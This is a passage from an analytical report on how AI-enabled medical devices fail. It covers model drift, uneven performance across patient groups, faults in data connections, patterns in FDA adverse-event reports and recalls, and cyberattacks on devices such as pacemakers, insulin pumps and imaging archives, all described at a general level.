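The largest study of drift discussed here concerns the Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score, which the Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses to find high-risk patients. A logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of learned model, estimates each veteran's chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. The VA then converts these estimates into percentile scores from 0 to 99, and several of its programs treat a score of 90 or more as high risk.

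*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) applied the original formula to the records of 7.2 million veterans, using one score per person per year from 2016 to 2020. The formula stayed fixed, so any change in performance had to come from the patients, their care or the way staff recorded it.

| | 2016 scores | 2020 scores |
|---|---|---|
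| Veterans hospitalized or dead within 90 days | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Flagged veterans who had the outcome | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| Veterans without the outcome whom the score flagged | 8.5% | 8.8% |

The small change in the last row amounts to 18,288 additional false positives in a population of over five million. There was no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores. Most of the shifts in inputs came with the pandemic and involved office visits, telehealth, hospital stays, and measurements such as albumin and blood pressure.

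When Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without the inputs that had shifted, the drift was no smaller. Their figures suggest that most of the additional false positives arose because hospitalizations and deaths had become less common. A score of 90 or more marks about a tenth of the veterans every year, however healthy they are. In 2016 that tenth included about 48% of the veterans who went on to have the outcome. If it had included the same proportion in 2020, when fewer veterans had the outcome, about 14.4% of the flagged veterans would have had it. The actual figure was 14.3%, so the score ranked patients almost as well as before. Some of the veterans counted as false positives may also have been seriously ill but stayed away from hospitals during the pandemic.

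The drift still had practical effects. The VA tracks how many high-risk veterans receive palliative care, which aims to relieve the symptoms of serious illness. Among the high-risk veterans who had a palliative care visit, the share of false positives rose from 61% to 69% between the 2018 and 2020 scores. The predicted risks also became less accurate for patients in the highest-risk groups, although the usual measure of how well the model ranked patients by risk remained stable. Nobody measured whether this left any veteran worse off.

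### Drift in models of kidney injury

Models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, have drifted in similar ways. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes work by Davis and colleagues, who built several models with data on patients admitted to VA hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The models' AUROC stayed fairly steady at about 0.75. But the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and the models increasingly overestimated the risk. Later patients were also older, more often had cancer or diabetes, and took different medicines.

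Drift can also make a model worse at ranking patients by risk. *Identifying and evaluating barriers for the implementation of machine learning* reports that, in experiments on intensive care data, the AUROC of a kidney-injury model fell from 0.86 to 0.70 under drift, while that of hospital readmission models fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. A hospital therefore cannot assume that two models will decline by similar amounts, even when both use the same records.

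Older risk scores drifted in the same way. EuroSCORE estimates a heart surgery patient's chance of dying in the hospital. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports how it performed in a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start of the study, EuroSCORE predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and only 2.8% died. The predicted rate had grown from about 1.4 times the actual rate to 2.7 times. Learned models differ mainly in having more inputs, any of which can shift, and a relationship between inputs and output that is harder for a doctor to inspect.

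### Uneven performance across groups

A model can also perform well on average but poorly for some patients from its first day in use. Suppose a device detects 90% of 900 cases in one group of patients and 60% of 100 cases in another. Its overall sensitivity is 87%, even though it misses 40% of cases in the smaller group.

One cause of performance gaps between groups is a shortage of training examples from the smaller group. The intensive care experiments also tested for such gaps. The kidney-injury model's AUROC was 0.86 at baseline, 0.78 in a test labeled White-Black and 0.79 in one labeled White-Latinx.

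Another cause is a badly chosen target. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an algorithm that used health care spending as a stand-in for how ill people were, so it systematically underestimated illness among Black patients. If a health system spends less on some patients than on others who are equally ill, a model can predict spending accurately and still rank those patients too low. More training data would improve the spending predictions without correcting the ranking.

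Models may also rely on features that have no medical meaning. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical skin cancer detector that responds to the contrast between a mole and the skin around it, and so wrongly flags more harmless moles on pale skin. They argue that a device should give similar outputs for similar patients, a property they call algorithmic stability. In mathematical terms there should be a constant K such that, for any two patients,

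difference in output ≤ K × difference in inputs

If K is small, a minor difference between patients can cause only a minor difference in the result. But deciding which differences are minor is difficult. Images of a benign mole and a cancer may differ by only a few pixels, and a device that ignored those pixels would be stable but unable to tell the two apart.

Older instruments can also perform differently across patient groups, as with the pulse oximeter errors described earlier. A laboratory can usually trace these differences to a physical cause, but with a learned model, researchers may first have to discover which groups to compare.

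### Locked and adaptive models

Choosing between a locked and an adaptive model is partly a choice between two accident risks. A locked model stays the same until its manufacturer releases a new version, so it can go out of date. An adaptive model keeps learning from new data while in use, so it can get worse after testing has ended.

Manufacturers can update a locked model in several ways. For small, frequent shifts, Kolla and colleagues suggest recalibration, which adjusts only the model's outputs. For large, lasting shifts, they suggest retraining on new data. Recalibration would do little to reduce the CAN score's false positives. The VA flags patients by rank, and the usual recalibration methods don't change the ranking, so the VA would keep flagging the same patients.

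Retraining can also fail because a model that works changes the data its successor learns from. Suppose patients with a certain pattern of symptoms have a 40% risk of sepsis without early treatment, and a model alerts doctors to every risk above 30%. The doctors treat these patients early, and only 20% develop sepsis. If a developer retrains the model on the new records without accounting for the treatment, it will predict a 20% risk for the same symptoms. The model will then stop alerting doctors to these patients, the doctors will stop treating them early, and the risk will return to 40%. An adaptive model could go through this cycle without anyone deciding to retrain it.

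HCN's *Unraveling the Unpredictable*, a digest of research on this problem, reports simulations in which retraining a model or introducing another one reduced specificity by 8% to 39%. Using a kidney-injury model and a mortality model at the same time could make each 1% to 28% less effective. The simulations show that such losses can happen, but not how often they happen in hospitals. However, Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study of kidney-injury prediction in which drift varied and updating the model could improve its performance.

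A conventional blood test also stays fixed between versions and can become less suitable as patients change. Adaptive models have no close counterpart in older devices. A thermometer that revised its own scale every week based on recent readings would be very hard to test.

### Varying answers from generative models

Generative models, which produce text or images, add another problem because they can give different outputs for the same input. A large language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. The software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

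Suppose that a model is summarizing a patient's record and reaches the insulin dose. It gives a 98% probability to the correct figure, 10 units, and 2% to 100 units. A tester who tries the case once will most likely see the right answer. Over 50 uses, the chance of at least one tenfold error is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64, or 64%

Developers can set a generative model to always choose the most probable next word. This removes most of the variation for an identical input, but the most probable word can still be wrong, and a small change in the wording of the question can still change the answer. Hospitals can check a locked image model by running stored scans through it and looking for any change in output. With a generative model, they need to run each case many times and judge whether differently worded answers mean the same thing.

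No device on the FDA's list used generative AI as of September 2026, so most of the evidence about generative AI comes from other clinical software. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a language model that advised clinicians in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Reviewers judged its recommendations actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters (7.8%), and 67 of the harmful recommendations ended up in the final records. In 118 encounters, the system fully removed an existing risk. A later randomized trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and no serious adverse events that the investigators attributed to the system.

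### When the parts work and the connection fails

An AI-enabled device often takes its data from equipment that another company made, over a network that a third company runs. Even when each component works as designed, data can go missing, arrive late, arrive twice or end up in the wrong patient's record, all of which also happened in hospitals with paper records.

| Problem | How it can arise | Older counterpart |
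|---|---|---|
| Data never arrive | A transmitter reaches a preset limit and stops sending | A laboratory report gets lost in the mail |
| Data arrive late | A phone stores readings until it has a signal | A test result sits unread on a desk |
| Data arrive twice | The sender receives no confirmation and sends again | A nurse copies one reading onto a chart twice |
| Data reach the wrong record | A clinic links a monitor to another patient's account | Someone swaps the labels on two blood tubes |

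A person used to handle the data at most of these steps. A nurse who sees two identical readings a second apart will probably suspect that one is a copy. Software will flag the duplicate only if a programmer thought of the problem and wrote a check for it.

**Missing data.** The Zio AT is a patch that records a patient's heart rhythm at home. According to Innolitics, it sends selected events by Bluetooth to a small gateway, which passes them over the cellular network to software that detects abnormal rhythms. The manufacturer, iRhythm, limited each patch to 100 transmissions for events in which the patient felt symptoms and 500 for events without symptoms. According to the FDA record of a recall that began in September 2022, the patch stopped sending events of a given type once it reached that type's limit. Notifications of dangerous rhythms could also be delayed until someone finished registering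 the patient.

Under a limit like this, the patients whose hearts trigger the most events lose the service first. A patient with five symptom-free events a day would use up 500 transmissions in 100 days, while one with 50 a day would use them up in ten.

Cardiovascular Business reported that the limit had been linked to several missed arrhythmias, including in two patients who died. iRhythm told the FDA that the issue was a "design limitation and not a nonconformance", meaning that the device had met its specification. If that is correct, testing each component against its specification would not have revealed the problem. In an inspection report, the FDA also cited an October 2021 complaint about a patient who died after a series of dangerous rhythms, without immediate notice to the prescriber. These records do not establish that an earlier alert would have saved any of these patients.

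A gap in the Zio AT's transmissions matters much less for a patient whose doctor plans to read the full recording two weeks later than for a high-risk patient, who needs monitoring in near real time. In a warning letter, the FDA (2023) objected that iRhythm had marketed the device for high-risk patients without seeking a new clearance.

The last step, from the software to the clinician, can also fail. Babic and colleagues found two reports about the WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets hospital staff follow patients' heart rates remotely. In both cases, the system did not deliver emergency alerts to the intended recipients. Neither patient suffered severe consequences, but according to the reports, a recurrence could cause serious injury or death.

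A late reading can be more dangerous than a missing one because it looks valid. Suppose a patient's glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL every minute and a reading of 180 takes half an hour to reach the insulin app. By then the true value is 120. If the target is 100 and each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, the app recommends 2 units when the patient needs half a unit. Even if the earlier fall has stopped, 2 units would lower glucose to about 40 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. This error can occur even when the sensor is accurate, the formula is correct and the network delivers the message unaltered. A time stamp on the reading would let the app reject it, provided that the clocks on both devices agree.

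**Duplicate data.** Duplicates often arise when a device resends data to prevent losses. A meter sends a reading to a phone, which stores it and returns a confirmation. If the confirmation is lost, the meter treats the reading as lost and sends it again. Unless each reading carries a unique number, the phone stores both copies. The recall described earlier involved a marketed device that logged a glucose reading twice because of a software fault.

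The effect of a duplicate entry depends on how the software uses it. Suppose an app bases its recommendation on the average of recent readings of 100, 100 and 250 mg/dL. The average is 150, and the correction dose is 1.25 units. If the app stores the 250 twice, the average rises to 175 and the dose to almost 1.9 units. If the app instead stores an insulin injection twice, it would overestimate the insulin already in the patient's body and recommend too little.

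**Data in the wrong record.** If a clinic links two patients' heart monitors to each other's accounts, one patient may be treated for a rhythm they do not have, while the other's dangerous rhythm is recorded under the wrong name. This can happen even when both monitors measure accurately and the model interprets both recordings correctly, so checks on signal quality will not reveal the error. The software would have to detect that the recording does not fit the patient's history, or staff would have to confirm the patient's identity when they attach the monitor.

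### Shared responsibility and shared services

Connected products also make it harder to say who must prevent these failures. Mitra and colleagues describe twiist, an automated insulin delivery system that the FDA authorized in 2025. It combines a Deka pump, a Tidepool control algorithm and a FreeStyle Libre glucose sensor. It does not use machine learning, but Mitra and colleagues expect AI-enabled diabetes products to become modular too. Even if each supplier tests its own part thoroughly, a fault may appear only when the parts work together, for example when a new version of the sensor's software reports a missing value as zero and the algorithm treats the zero as a measurement.

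Cloud services extend this dependence to companies outside the medical industry. Chase and colleagues note that regulators do not oversee cloud providers as they do device makers, and that a manufacturer that runs part of its device in the cloud becomes a partial operator of it. If the service stops, hospitals may be unable to treat patients even though their equipment is undamaged. Chase and colleagues recommend contingency plans and suggest that manufacturers require them in their contracts with cloud providers. For the insulin app, such a plan might be a written dosing table from the patient's physician.

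### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers from attack. The software runs deep inside the operating system so that malicious programs cannot easily switch it off, but this also meant that its failure crashed the entire computer. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted, and technicians had to repair them one by one.

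The CrowdStrike outage disrupted digital services at at least 759 US hospitals, according to a study covered in Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. The researchers identified 1,098 disrupted services, of which 239 (22%) were patient-facing, 169 were relevant to hospital operations and 58 were relevant to research. The count covers digital services of all kinds and does not show how many AI-enabled devices stopped working or whether any patient was harmed. Such an outage could easily affect an AI-enabled device, though, because a model that reads CT scans cannot help a stroke team if the computer that runs it, or the one that displays its alerts, will not start.

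The outage was an accident, but it was as widespread as a large cyberattack. Like the ransomware attack on Elekta described earlier, it spread through a service that many hospitals shared. Older equipment had shared dependencies too. A power failure could stop every machine in a building that lacked a generator, but it could not stop machines in hundreds of hospitals across the country on the same morning.

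Hospitals could reduce this risk by trying each update on a few computers before installing it on the rest. However, security updates are the hardest to delay because they often fix weaknesses that attackers already know about.

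## What adverse-event reports and recalls show about accidents

A single hospital often sees too few failures of a device to recognize a pattern, as happened with the Therac-25. In the United States, the FDA collects reports of suspected failures in a public database, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE), and keeps a separate public record of recalls. Researchers have searched both sources for AI-enabled devices. Their counts are the broadest evidence available about accidents in ordinary use, but they are easy to misread.

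### How the FDA collects reports

An adverse event report tells a regulator that a device may have malfunctioned or contributed to an injury or death. The FDA receives several hundred thousand of these a year, according to the FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, which also sets out who must report what:

- Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. A malfunction counts if it would be likely to cause or contribute to death or serious injury if it happened again.
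- Hospitals, nursing homes and similar facilities must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. They have no duty to report malfunctions that hurt nobody.
- Doctors, patients and anyone else may report voluntarily.

Suppose the insulin app recommends 12 units to a patient who needs 2, and the patient notices and calls the manufacturer. Nobody is hurt, but the manufacturer must still report the malfunction if a repeat would be likely to injure someone seriously. If a nurse notices the same error on a hospital ward, the FDA may not hear of it unless somebody tells the manufacturer or files a voluntary report.

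The person reporting classifies the event as a malfunction, an injury or a death, chooses codes for the type of problem, and describes what happened. The report does not establish that the device caused the event. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using reports to calculate how often events occur, compare devices or track changes over time. Even the number of events is uncertain, because one report can summarize several events, and a hospital and a manufacturer can each report the same event.

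In March 2026 the FDA announced that the Adverse Event Monitoring System would replace MAUDE in May. The new system combines reports on devices with those on drugs, vaccines, food and other products, and the FDA intends it to make the data more consistent. The studies described here all used MAUDE.

### Why the studies' totals differ

Three research teams counted reports about AI-enabled devices and got very different totals, although the mix of events was similar.

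| Study | Devices covered | Reports | Malfunctions | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 devices authorized by July 2023 | 489 | 94% | 6% |
| Babic and colleagues | 823 devices with 510(k) clearance, 2010–2023 | 943 | 91% | 9% |
| Mitra and colleagues | AI-enabled devices with reports from 2015 to 2024 | Over 1,460 | 92% | 8% |

Part of the difference comes from the lists of devices, the years covered, and how reports were matched to devices. Lin and colleagues matched them by FDA authorization number, which many reports lack. Searching by product name finds more reports but can also include reports about an older version that had no AI.

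Researchers must also decide which products count as AI-enabled. A smaller review, which Mitra and colleagues cite, included a device only if its FDA documents or marketing material confirmed that it used machine learning. The review covered 266 reports from January 2015 to October 2021.

A few products can shift any of these totals. Babic and colleagues found that 319 of their 943 reports concerned a system that identifies microbes and 275 concerned the Dario glucose monitoring system, together 63% of the reports. They also state that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% figure is hard to reconcile with their breakdown by product code, in which the four largest codes account for 776 reports, or 82%. Either way, most reports concern a handful of products, so the totals provide little information about the hundreds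 of others.

### Mostly ordinary problems

Most of the reported problems could have occurred in a device without a learned model. Dario users reported wrong glucose readings, and some had made mistakes such as using expired test strips. In the reports that Mitra and colleagues collected, the most common problem was poor image quality (421 reports), followed by false negatives (103) and high readings (73). Another 295 reports had no problem code.

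Mitra and colleagues also cite the review of 266 reports, which found that over 80% of events involved problems with acquiring data. In 203 of these events, the device captured no data at all, usually because of a mechanical or electrical fault such as a broken part, an overheated component or a scan that stopped partway. Only 15 involved images or readings that contained errors, so the finding is weak evidence that models often receive wrong measurements. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. Errors in an algorithm's processing were the main problem in 25 reports, or about 9%.

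The same review classed 43 events (16%) as harmful. In 23 of these, the harm was extra X-ray exposure, typically because staff had to repeat a scan. Ten of the 18 events that came from mistakes in using a device involved harm, compared with 33 of the 248 that came from the device itself. This comparison probably exaggerates the danger of user mistakes relative to device faults. Manufacturers must report serious malfunctions even if nobody is hurt, whereas harmless user mistakes are less likely to be reported.

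Some user mistakes were still serious. Five people with a home heart monitor received a result of "normal sinus rhythm" while having a heart attack. The monitor detects irregular rhythms but cannot detect heart attacks, which can occur while the rhythm is normal, so the result may have been correct each time. At least one of the five delayed seeking care because of it.

A few reports concern the task the model was trained to do. In a 2024 report that Mitra and colleagues list, the AI used with an implanted heart monitor classified a real episode of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke) as false. Reuters found a report alleging that ultrasound software had mislabeled parts of a fetus.

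The microbe reports are harder to classify. The system compares a sample's test results with a library of known profiles, and many of the misidentifications seem to have come from gaps in that library. These gaps resemble gaps in a model's training data, but MAUDE records the resulting errors as ordinary malfunctions. Misidentifying a microbe can lead to the wrong treatment and endanger a patient's life, but Babic and colleagues could not tell from the reports how serious most of the errors were.

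### Missing details and misleading labels

Many reports lack the information needed to investigate them. Babic and colleagues compared four fields in reports on AI-enabled devices with the same fields in reports on medical devices in general.

| Missing information | AI-enabled devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
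| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Nearly all reports lack a location, so the omission has little to do with AI. But it matters more for a learned model because the model's performance can vary between hospitals. Without a location, the FDA cannot tell whether ten false negatives came from ten hospitals or from one whose patients differ from those in the training data. Manufacturers sometimes asked users for more details and received no reply.

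The labels can also mislead a reader who sees only the totals. Two of the 943 reports are labeled as deaths, both involving users of the Dario system. In one, the patient's spouse reported the death, and a later clarification established that it was unrelated to the device. In the other, the patient had many health problems and nothing indicated that the device was involved. Under FDA rules, a report should count as a death only if the reporter believes that the device may have contributed, so neither report belongs in that category.

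Another report, classed as an injury, concerned HeartFlow, a service that uses CT scans to estimate blood flow in the arteries of the heart. A patient who received a negative result in January 2019 later had severe chest pain and needed urgent treatment. HeartFlow's investigation attributed the false negative to a mistake by one of its analysts, not to the software. The event type does not show whether a person or the software made the error, which matters when counting failures of learned models.

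### Why drift and bias rarely appear in reports

Drift and bias usually become visible only across many patients, but the reporting system deals with individual events, so the shortage of reports about these problems does not show that they are rare.

Suppose a hospital installs software that detects 90% of cases of a disease, and three years later it detects only 80%. If the hospital has 50 cases a year, the software goes from missing about five a year to missing about ten. Doctors already know that it misses some cases, so each miss looks like an expected error and nobody has a particular malfunction to report. To notice the decline, someone would have to follow up all 50 patients every year. Even then, a difference of five cases at one hospital could be due to chance.

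Poor calibration is equally hard to report, because no single patient's result can prove a predicted risk wrong. Babic and colleagues argue that none of the FDA's categories suits this kind of failure, or a change in the patients a hospital uses a device on.

The database has fields for a patient's age, sex, race and ethnicity, so researchers could in principle check whether one group appears in the reports unusually often. But they would need to know how many patients in each group had used the device. A group might account for half the reports because the software works badly for it, or because it makes up half the users.

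Doctors may also stop using a disappointing product without telling anyone. If triage software gives unhelpful advice and staff learn to ignore it, they have little reason to file a report. The manufacturer may then receive fewer complaints even as the staff's opinion of the software gets worse.

### Recalls and their classes

Recalls apply to marketed devices that violate the laws the FDA enforces. Manufacturers start most recalls voluntarily, though the FDA can order one in rare cases. The recall described earlier, for duplicate glucose readings, involved the Dario app. Its manufacturer released a corrected version and asked users to install it, and the FDA record lists 126,271 affected units, according to Mitra and colleagues.

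The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by the danger the product poses:

- **Class I:** there is a reasonable probability that using the product will cause serious harm or death.
- **Class II:** the product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or the probability of serious harm is remote.
- **Class III:** the product is unlikely to cause harm.

A recall's class reflects the harm a product could cause, so a Class I recall does not mean that the product has injured anyone. The HIT antibody test recall is Class I even though the manufacturer had reported no serious injuries. The Dario recall was Class II. Some recalls concern security weaknesses instead of accidental faults.

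### How many AI-enabled devices companies have recalled

Companies have recalled roughly one in twenty AI-enabled devices, according to three studies. Lin and colleagues found recalls for 40 of 691 devices (5.8%). Lee, Kramer and colleagues, in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found recalls for 60 of 950 (6.3%) in November 2024. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted recalls for 43 of 903 (4.8%) up to August 2024.

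Studies differ more on the number of recalls than on the number of recalled devices. Lin and colleagues counted 113 recalls, 27 of them for a single device. Lee and colleagues counted 182 recall events, but they treated each pairing of a recall number and a device as one event, so a single fault shared by three devices can count three times.

Lee and colleagues found that 79 of their 182 recall events (43%) occurred within a year of the device's clearance, about double the proportion reported for all 510(k) devices. This proportion can mislead because many AI-enabled devices are new, and new devices can contribute only early recalls. For example, a device cleared in early 2024 could not, by November 2024, have had a recall more than a year after clearance.

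However, the newness of the devices does not fully explain why recalls were concentrated early. Lee and colleagues also estimated the share of devices that remained free of recalls over time, using a method that accounts for some devices having shorter follow-up. The share was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. About 3.4% of devices therefore had their first recall within a year, compared with an average of about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

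### What caused the recalls

In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues compared the recorded root causes of 162 recalls of AI-enabled devices with those of two larger groups of recalls. The first group was recalls they linked to software by searching FDA records for the word "software". The second was recalls of 510(k) devices in general, excluding devices on the FDA's AI list.

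| Recorded root cause | AI-enabled devices (162 recalls) | Software-related recalls (9,639) | 510(k) devices in general (43,100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software design | 42% | 32% | 7% |
| Still under investigation by the manufacturer | 23% | 6% | 9% |
| Device design | 8% | 15% | 14% |
| Process control | 7% | 5% | 11% |
| Faulty material or component | 1% | 8% | 11% |

The recall causes for AI-enabled devices look much more like those for other software than those for devices in general. The category "software design" covers both badly trained models and ordinary programming mistakes, and none of the 42 causes that Chen and colleagues list refers to training data or drift. Many of these recalls are recent, which may partly explain why a large share are still under investigation.

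The individual recalls also involve many familiar faults. Lin and colleagues attributed 85 of the 113 recalls they studied (75%) to software issues. These included a program that could bring up a different patient's images when a doctor compared scans, and scanners that could display images reversed. Other recalls concerned weak batteries, a probe handle that could crack, and lubricating grease that could leave spots or lines on head scans.

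### Clinical testing and the risk of recall

Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The analysis adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device since 2020.

The difference was similar in Ren and colleagues' raw counts. Companies had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of devices with one. They had also recalled 7.2% of devices whose public documents did not make clear whether a study existed.

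But the association was much weaker when Ren and colleagues considered over 30 characteristics together. They estimated a hazard ratio of 1.39 for devices with missing information, meaning that at any given time a recall was about 39% more likely than for devices with a study. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference (a ratio of 1) and even with a slightly lower risk.

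Ren and colleagues nevertheless describe missing information as one of the most significant factors. They counted a factor as increasing risk if their model gave at least an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. This allows up to a 20% chance that the true association is zero or negative. That threshold may be reasonable for finding warning signs, but meeting it is weak evidence that better testing would prevent recalls.

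Ren and colleagues found a clearer association with hardware. Companies had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, compared with 2.1% of standalone software, and the hazard ratio was 4.45 (1.92 to 10.66). A scanner has motors, cables and cooling systems that can fail, and a recall for any of these counts as a recall of an AI-enabled device. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether a product included hardware. If companies test the AI in scanners less often than they test standalone diagnostic software, some of the apparent benefit of clinical testing could be due to the lower recall rate of standalone software.

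### The TruDi sinus surgery system

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to it in 2021, about three years after it went on sale. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events after it.

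At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports. Most of these cases allegedly involved wrong information about an instrument's location. In one, a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. In two others, patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients sued in Texas over their operations, which took place in June 2022 and May 2023. They allege that TruDi's AI contributed to their injuries, and one suit argues that the product was safer before the change. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the injuries and TruDi or its AI. Both suits were ongoing when Reuters published its investigation, and Reuters could not independently verify the allegations.

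The concern in the lawsuits is plausible, because a software change can introduce a defect into a working system, but the timing alone cannot show that the learned model was responsible. According to an Acclarent post quoted by Reuters, the model identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. The alleged failures mostly concerned the position of the instruments, which a navigation system has to track with or without AI. The system could show the wrong position because of a fault in the tracking equipment, poor alignment between the scan and the patient's head, or a software change that affected more than path planning. An artery can tear during surgery even when the display is accurate.

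To distinguish these possibilities, investigators would need the patient's scan, the software version, and a record of what the system displayed and where the instrument actually was. A short report to the FDA rarely contains all of this. Lawyers in the two cases may be able to obtain more of it, though a court has restricted access to some of the medical records.

### No count of uses, so no rate

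The rise in TruDi reports is also hard to interpret because nobody has published the number of operations. The FDA received about eight reports in three years before the change, or 2.7 a year, and at least 100 in about four years afterward, or 25 a year. That is a ninefold increase in reports, but the risk per operation depends on two other numbers:

risk per operation = reports ÷ (operations × share of events that people report)

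The same reports could reflect an unchanged risk or a ninefold increase, depending on how many operations took place and what share of events people reported. Suppose, using invented figures, that surgeons used TruDi in 2,000 operations a year before the change and people reported 10% of events. The risk was then 2.7 ÷ (2,000 × 0.10), or about 1.3%. If use grew to 10,000 operations a year and the reporting share doubled to 20%, perhaps because surgeons had heard about the problems, the later risk was 25 ÷ (10,000 × 0.20), or about 1.3% again. If neither number had changed, the later risk would have been about 12%.

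The same gap affects comparisons between companies. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of AI-enabled devices but accounted for 92% of recall events. They suggest that investor pressure to launch products quickly may be one reason. Another possibility is that these companies' products are more widely used, which gives more people a chance to discover faults. Babic and colleagues note that a manufacturer may also have many reports because it files them unusually diligently.

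Reports still help identify kinds of failure that nobody anticipated. Two accounts of undelivered emergency alerts, like those about the WAVE monitoring platform, are enough to justify an investigation even if nobody knows how many alerts the system delivered correctly. To estimate how often such failures happen, the FDA would also need a count of uses. Manufacturers of connected products could often supply this count, since software on their servers can record every analysis it performs, but MAUDE has no field for it.

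## Attacks on a device's software, network and cloud services

An intruder can deliberately cause many of the failures described so far, often without altering the learned model. The intruder can instead change the data the model receives, change what the surrounding software does with its output, or stop the device from running. Conventional devices are vulnerable to the same attacks, and most of the evidence comes from these devices and from attacks on whole hospitals.

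### How an intruder affects a device

**Changing commands or settings.** In the earlier dose calculation, a patient with a glucose of 180 mg/dL and a correction factor of 40 (the fall in glucose per unit of insulin) needed 2 units. If an intruder changes the factor stored in the insulin app to 20, the app recommends 4 units, which would lower glucose to about 20 mg/dL, a level that can kill. The sensor and the model still work correctly, so testing them would not reveal the change. A separate limit on the maximum dose helps only if the intruder cannot change that too. A patient using an automated insulin delivery system might never see the dose.

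**Altering stored data.** Software that reads CT scans often gets them from the hospital's central picture archive. An intruder who moves a scan into another patient's record can cause the same errors as the accidental mix-ups described earlier. If an intruder deletes the record of a recent injection from the insulin app, the app could recommend the same insulin again. The next section covers a different technique, making subtle changes to an image that mislead the model itself.

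Ransomware can make a device or its cloud service unavailable by encrypting data that the device needs. The attackers don't have to understand the device or even know that it exists, because encrypting the hospital's servers can be enough to stop it working.

An intruder can often start with other connected equipment instead of the device itself. According to an FBI notice cited by Mitra and colleagues, about 53% of connected medical and other smart devices in hospitals have known critical vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Medical devices patients rely on most are least prepared for quantum attacks* (2026) reports that the security company Forescout found more than 5,500 medical information systems exposed online, about 40% of them picture archives.

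### A laboratory demonstration on a defibrillator

In 2008, a team of American computer scientists and a cardiologist showed that they could take control of an implantable defibrillator, a device that shocks the heart out of a dangerous rhythm. They used radio equipment to read patient data from it, change its settings and make it deliver a shock. They tested the device, which had no learned model, on a laboratory bench, with the equipment within a few centimeters of it and no patient involved.

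The experiment showed that such an attack was possible, but not that anyone was likely to attempt it. It also drew attention to a design problem that is still difficult. A defibrillator that accepts commands from any programmer is easy to attack, but restricting it to commands from the patient's own clinic could prevent an emergency doctor in another city from adjusting it.

### Vulnerabilities that led to recalls

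**Pacemakers.** In August 2017 the FDA announced a recall of about 465,000 Abbott (formerly St. Jude Medical) pacemakers in the United States. The devices had a weakness that somebody near the patient could have used to change the heart's pacing or drain the battery. The FDA knew of no patient harmed this way. Clinics could fix the weakness by updating the pacemaker's built-in software, which took about three minutes and required no surgery.

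The update also carried a risk of accidents. In the company's earlier updates, about 0.003% of devices had stopped working completely. At that rate, about 14 pacemakers would have failed if all 465,000 patients had received the update. Doctors had to weigh this small risk against the risk of an attack, which nobody could measure.

**Insulin pumps.** *Hospital cybersecurity risks and gaps* describes a recall of Medtronic insulin pumps, prompted by the risk that outsiders could wirelessly access the pump's remote control and adjust the treatment. An attacker could cause a fatal overdose, or withhold insulin until the patient developed diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Medtronic could not adequately update the older pumps it recalled in 2019, so it offered patients replacements. It later recalled remote controls. The FDA said in 2019 that it knew of no confirmed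 injuries from the weakness.

**Imaging software.** In November 2026, *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) reported a Class II recall of IntelePACS, Intelerad's picture archive. An attacker could take over an administrator's session, change or delete imaging studies, and lock out legitimate users. Intelerad told hospitals to restrict access while it developed patches. Software that takes images from the archive, including AI-enabled devices, would have no obvious way to detect altered images.

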